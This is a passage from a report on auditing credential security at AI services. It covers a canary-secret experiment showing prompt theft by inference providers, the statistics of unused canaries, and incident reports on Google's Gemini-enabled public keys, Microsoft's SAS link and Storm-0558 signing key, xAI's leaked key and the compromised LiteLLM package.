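| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself | 28 May to 11 November |
| MiniMax | Its security system stored links from prompts and opened some to check for threats | No dates given; it says this has stopped |
| Atlas Cloud | The links were opened after it forwarded prompts to MiniMax | No dates given |

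MiniMax's explanation could account for the visits from Singapore, although a check made two days after the model has answered comes too late to protect that conversation. MiniMax said that it had not kept whole conversations and had deleted the stored links. Its public statement did not address the Feishu link or the attempts to download private code named in the prompts. Dragos noticed those attempts after the visits to links appeared to stop on 22 October, and nobody has established who made them.

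Together AI described an incident that connects the two methods in this section. A credential exposed in code gave a stranger access to stored prompts, which may have contained other companies' credentials.

OpenRouter said that nobody had broken into its own systems. It removed three providers, notified customers who might be affected, and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models. Some of those were precautions. ENTER.CO names the removed providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them. Atlas Cloud stopped sending requests to MiniMax and told affected customers to treat any secrets in their prompts as exposed.

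### What an unused canary proves

The experiment does not show that every AI provider leaks, as Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) points out. It also does not clear the providers whose canaries nobody used. Suppose each planted secret has a probability *p* of being stolen and then used while the auditor is watching. The chance that none of *n* secrets gives an alarm is

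(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

If an auditor plants 1,000 secrets and none is used, they can be 95% confident that *p*, the chance that a planted secret is stolen and used, is below about 0.3%. But *p* depends on the thief's behaviour as well as the provider's security. If a thief copies every prompt but tries only one secret in a thousand, *p* is 0.1%, and there is about a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 planted secrets will be used.

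Planted credentials would miss some thefts. A company that quietly kept prompts to train its own models would have no reason to log in with the keys. A careful attacker may also recognise planted keys, because TruffleHog can identify some AWS canaries without using them and an attacker's software could do the same. Planting several kinds of secret makes a leak harder to hide, because someone who ignores AWS keys might still open a planted link.

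According to Techno-Science, one link was first opened from China 24 days after Dragos sent it, and Dragos saw others used months after a single request. An auditor who stopped watching after a week would have missed them. A test also can't detect later break-ins. According to Phala, the attacker may have had access for only two days in October, so a test in September would have found nothing.

Customers can run a smaller version of this test by sending a different fake secret for each provider and privacy setting they use and recording where each one went. Moore recommends this, along with filters that remove keys in known formats from prompts. Like scanners, these filters will miss ordinary passwords. OpenRouter plans to permanently add Dragos's method to its checks and to require providers to pass validation before any of the 125 endpoints regains its zero-retention label.

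## Incident reports

Scans and planted secrets help an auditor estimate how often credentials leak. Incident reports can add details that outsiders rarely see, such as a key's age, a gap in the logs or a dismissed alert. The five cases below involve Google, Microsoft (twice), xAI and the software gateway LiteLLM. Nothing suggests that any of the secrets was weak when it was created, so an audit of key generation alone would probably have missed all five.

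### Google's public keys and Gemini

Google used one kind of API key both to identify which project to bill and to control access to Gemini. Google told developers to paste the key into web pages that display a Google map. In its security checklist for Firebase, its service for building apps, Google also told them that API keys were not secrets. But if anyone turned on the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project, the old keys could call Gemini too. Truffle Security found that Google did not warn the owners, and that a new key worked with every service in its project unless the owner restricted it.

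An attacker only had to copy the key from the page's source and send it to Gemini. With it, the attacker could access files the owner had uploaded and run up the owner's bill or use up the quota. The 2,863 live keys that Truffle Security found belonged to banks, security companies and Google itself, among others. One had been on the public website of a Google product since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

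Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. Google reclassified it as a bug on 2 December, after seeing examples from its own websites.

The damage the flaw caused is harder to determine. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (February 2026) reported that nobody knew whether attackers had used it. The article also mentioned a Reddit user who blamed a stolen key for $82,314 in charges over two days, about 457 times the user's normal monthly bill. That account does not establish whether the key was an old public one or a Gemini key that leaked in the usual way. Truffle Security later heard from other developers, one of whom described a million-dollar bill, but these are also the victims' own accounts.

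As part of Google's fix, the Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026, according to Google's announcement on its developer forum. Google also planned to reject all standard keys by September and replace them with authorisation keys, each tied to a service account and limited to Gemini by default. In early September, Google still described this as a future change, and searches found no later statement that it had happened. Abbi Labs' guide *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), updated on 29 November, mentions only the rejection of unrestricted keys. Auditors should therefore not assume that all standard keys have stopped working.

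Google's announcement told owners to restrict their existing keys to Gemini or create new ones. If an owner had restricted a key that was already on a web page, the page's map would have stopped working, but anyone could still have used the key for Gemini.

Requests made with the new authorisation keys do not appear in the service account's usage metrics, according to a copy of Google's June instructions kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026). An auditor who relies on those metrics will miss any abuse of these keys.

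Deleting a key may not stop an attacker immediately. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports a test by the security company Aikido, which in each of ten trials created a Google key, deleted it, and kept sending three to five requests a second with it. Deleted keys worked for up to 23 minutes, long enough for several thousand requests at that rate.

The owners had published the keys on Google's advice, so even a perfect random generator would not have helped. An auditor could have found the problem only by comparing each key's current permissions with those it had when the owner published it. The same check would be useful at any company that adds an AI service to an existing platform.

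### Microsoft's 38-terabyte storage link

In 2023, the security company Wiz found a link in a public GitHub repository where Microsoft's AI researchers shared models for image recognition. The link should have opened only the models, but Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that it opened the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. The private files contained backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft (2023) said that the link exposed no customer data.

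Such a link contains a shared access signature (SAS) token, which works much like a signed token:

1. The user chooses which files the link will open, what visitors may do with them and when the link expires.
2. The user's browser downloads the storage account's key from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
3. The browser signs the chosen terms with that key and adds the signature to the link.
4. When someone opens the link, Azure checks the signature and applies the terms.

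Azure takes no part in the third step, so it has no record that the link exists. An administrator cannot list the links people have made, and the storage account still looks private. If the administrator has turned on logging, the logs show a link only after someone has used it. For the type of token in this case, an administrator can cancel one link only by replacing the account key, which also cancels every other link signed with that key.

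The researchers first published a link on 20 July 2020. It expired on 5 October 2021, and the next day they replaced it with one valid until 2051. Microsoft recommends a lifetime of an hour or less for such links. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later.

Microsoft's regular scans of its own public repositories had already detected the link, but the company wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. An auditor should therefore confirm that the scanner runs and also check a sample of dismissed alerts.

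The link also let visitors change and delete files. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have replaced the models with malicious versions, because their format can run code when a user loads them. A signature on the models could have exposed the change, but only if the researchers kept the signing key outside that storage account. The computer backups in the account contained private keys.

Microsoft maintains that the SAS feature had no vulnerability and that the researchers misused it. Wiz blames the feature as well, because nobody can monitor the tokens its users create. Both accounts fit the facts, since the researchers chose the wrong settings for the token and Azure's design kept administrators from noticing.

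An audit of key generation would have found a sound account key and a valid signature. An audit of issued credentials would also have missed the link if it relied on Azure's records. The auditor would have had to identify who could read the account key, since any of them could make links, and then search public code for those links.

### The signing key that Storm-0558 stole

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and more than 500 related personal accounts. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. The group took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. It had a Microsoft token-signing key from 2016, which let it make valid login tokens without anyone's password.

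The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports the results of a US government inquiry. The Board interviewed 20 organisations, had Microsoft's full cooperation and concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

One cause was the age of the key. Microsoft replaced the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand, and infrequently. In 2021, after the manual process contributed to a major outage, it stopped replacing them. It had planned to retire the 2016 key that March but delayed. No system alerted staff to old keys that were still active, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

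A second fault greatly increased the damage. The key should have been valid only for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses. Microsoft had started publishing a single list of active public keys for both consumer and business accounts, but had not adequately updated the software that checked tokens, so some services, including business email, accepted tokens signed with either kind of key.

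The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, because it had paid for extra logs of who opened its mailboxes and had written its own rule to flag unusual access. Few if any of the other victims had those logs, and Microsoft could not supply them afterwards because it had never collected them. The first known break-in was on 15 May, but the standard logs went back only 30 days, so the group may have started earlier.

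Nobody has publicly established how the group got the key, according to BTW Media's *microsoft storm 0558 and the signing key failure*. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key during its creation and an attacker with a quantum computer. In September 2023, it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails. It later realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024.

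The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their signing keys and keep the logs while a key is active and for at least two years afterward. For the 2016 key, that would have meant keeping records from 2016 until at least mid-2025. The Board also listed practices that would have limited the damage or exposed the forgeries, each already in use at one or more large cloud companies.

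| Practice | What it does to a thief who has a signing key |
|---|---|
| Replace keys automatically, for example every month | The stolen key soon stops working |
| Record each token at issue and check the record when someone uses it | Forged tokens fail because they have no entry |
| Use a different key for each customer | The thief can reach only one customer |
| Add private data to genuine tokens | A forgery without the data raises an alarm, unless the thief copies it |
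| Keep keys in isolated systems such as hardware modules | The key is harder to steal in the first place |

Recording each token means going back to looking tokens up in a database. Google made this change where it could after hackers attacked it in 2009. The Board noted that the method cannot protect outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins.

An audit of key generation would not have prevented the theft, but a good record of the key's creation could have helped the investigation. A witnessed ceremony would have made theft during creation easier to rule out, and a hardware attestation that nobody could export the key would have made most other kinds of copying much less likely.

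A list of active signing keys and their ages would have been far more useful. Outsiders could probably have compiled part of it, because Microsoft published its active public keys. Anyone who saved a copy every few months could have noticed a key that was never removed.

### xAI's leaked key

The xAI case shows how slowly a company can respond to a simple leak. GitGuardian first warned the employee who had published the key on GitHub. The key still worked 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. xAI told GitGuardian to submit the problem through its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers who report flaws. A few hours later, the repository containing the key disappeared from GitHub.

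KrebsOnSecurity reported that the key gave access to at least 60 models, including an unreleased version of xAI's Grok and others that seemed to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys, who first publicised the leak, saw no sign that the key exposed users' data. The models might still have revealed details of the companies' internal work. xAI did not comment, and the public account does not establish whether anyone else used the key.

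Removing the repository did not revoke the key. It worked for at least 59 days after the warning, but KrebsOnSecurity does not report when xAI revoked it.

The key's randomness was irrelevant once the employee had published it. An auditor could have tested xAI's response by planting a harmless company key in public code and measuring how long the company took to revoke it. The test should include a warning sent only to the employee, since that warning failed in this incident. The auditor could also have asked why one employee's key could reach so many private models. Limiting the key to the models the employee needed would have made the leak much less serious.

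### The compromised LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is an attractive target because an organisation that runs it as a gateway keeps its keys for several AI companies in one place. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python registry PyPI. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the LiteLLM attack to Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their code before each release, and their system installed it without fixing the version. The scan ran in the same environment as the rest of the release process, where the long-lived credentials for publishing packages were stored as plain settings. The malicious scanner apparently copied these credentials, and the attackers used them to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

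The malicious code searched each victim's machine for secrets, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what it looked for:

- settings stored as environment variables, which often include API keys
- SSH keys
- credentials for the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft
- access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across groups of machines
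- database passwords

With LiteLLM version 1.82.7, the theft began only when a program loaded the infected part of the package. Version 1.82.8 was worse because installing it was enough to start the theft, as *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explains. Some victims may not have known they had LiteLLM, since other AI tools install it automatically.

LiteLLM told anyone who had installed or run either version to treat every credential on the machine as stolen. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) gives the same advice. Upgrading to a clean version would stop further theft, but the attackers would still have the credentials they had copied. For each API key, the owner had to create a new key with the company that issued it, switch every program that used the old key to the new one and then revoke the old one.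 For an SSH key, the owner also had to remove the old public key from every server that accepted it.

LiteLLM's instructions list replacing secrets before searching for the malicious file `litellm_init.pth`. That file could also steal any new keys saved on a machine that was still infected. It would have been safer to create the new secrets on a clean machine and rebuild the old one before using them there.

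LiteLLM told users to check for installations between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, much longer than the 40 minutes. It also published scripts that search an organisation's build records for the two versions. Its official Docker image and hosted service were not affected. LiteLLM did not say how many victims there were.

LiteLLM's key generator played no part in the attack. The attackers uploaded the packages directly to PyPI without changing the repository, so a review of the public source code would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the packages with the code would have exposed the attack. Afterwards, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the code, and all of them matched.

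An auditor could have prevented the attack by examining the release process, because anyone with access could see the shared environment, the long-lived publishing credentials and the unpinned scanner version. LiteLLM has since separated the stages of its release process and started moving to short-lived publishing credentials. It also signs all its Docker images with the same key. Users can fetch the public key from a fixed commit in the repository, so an attacker who later changed the repository could not swap the key unnoticed. The signatures will help only if LiteLLM keeps the private key away from the tools that scan its code, because malware that can copy a publishing password can also copy a signing key.

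### Unreported incidents and guessed keys

Outside organizations (Truffle Security, Wiz, the State Department and GitGuardian) raised the alarm in at least four of these cases. If they had not looked, the incidents might have remained secret or unnoticed, and nobody knows how many others have. The Cyber Safety Review Board urged cloud companies to report suspected attacks by foreign governments even when no law requires it. It also found that these companies do not always publish flaws they can fix without their customers' help.

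The public cases are a biased sample. Truffle Security, Wiz and GitGuardian search for exposed secrets, and outsiders have no comparable way to search for guessable keys. None of these five cases involved a weak generator, but that is poor evidence that AI companies' generators are sound.

A guessed key also leaves the same trace as a stolen one. A service's logs may record which key someone used, when and from which address, but not how that person got it. If Storm-0558 had calculated Microsoft's private key instead of copying it, the forged tokens would have been just as valid and the logs would have looked the same. An investigator who finds no leak is likely to assume that one happened and the evidence is gone.

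Failed attempts can sometimes distinguish a guessed key from a stolen one. In the earlier example of 6.6 million live keys from a 32-bit seed, only about one guess in 650 would succeed, whereas a stolen key usually works the first time. But an attacker can spread the wrong guesses over many addresses, and someone trying a list of old leaked keys would also produce failures. An attacker who guesses a token-signing secret offline sends the service no failed requests.

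Comparing victims can reveal more than examining one. If many stolen keys had nothing in common except that the same server created them in the same week, the generator would be the first thing to suspect. Only the service has the records for this comparison, and it won't make the comparison if it treats each theft as a separate customer's mistake.

A service could also test directly for guessing with decoy keys. It would create some extra keys with its normal generator, store their hashes as usual and immediately discard the keys. Nobody could steal a decoy later, so a login with one would almost certainly mean someone had guessed it. If 1% of the live keys were decoys, an attacker who found 300 working keys by guessing at random would have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one decoy.
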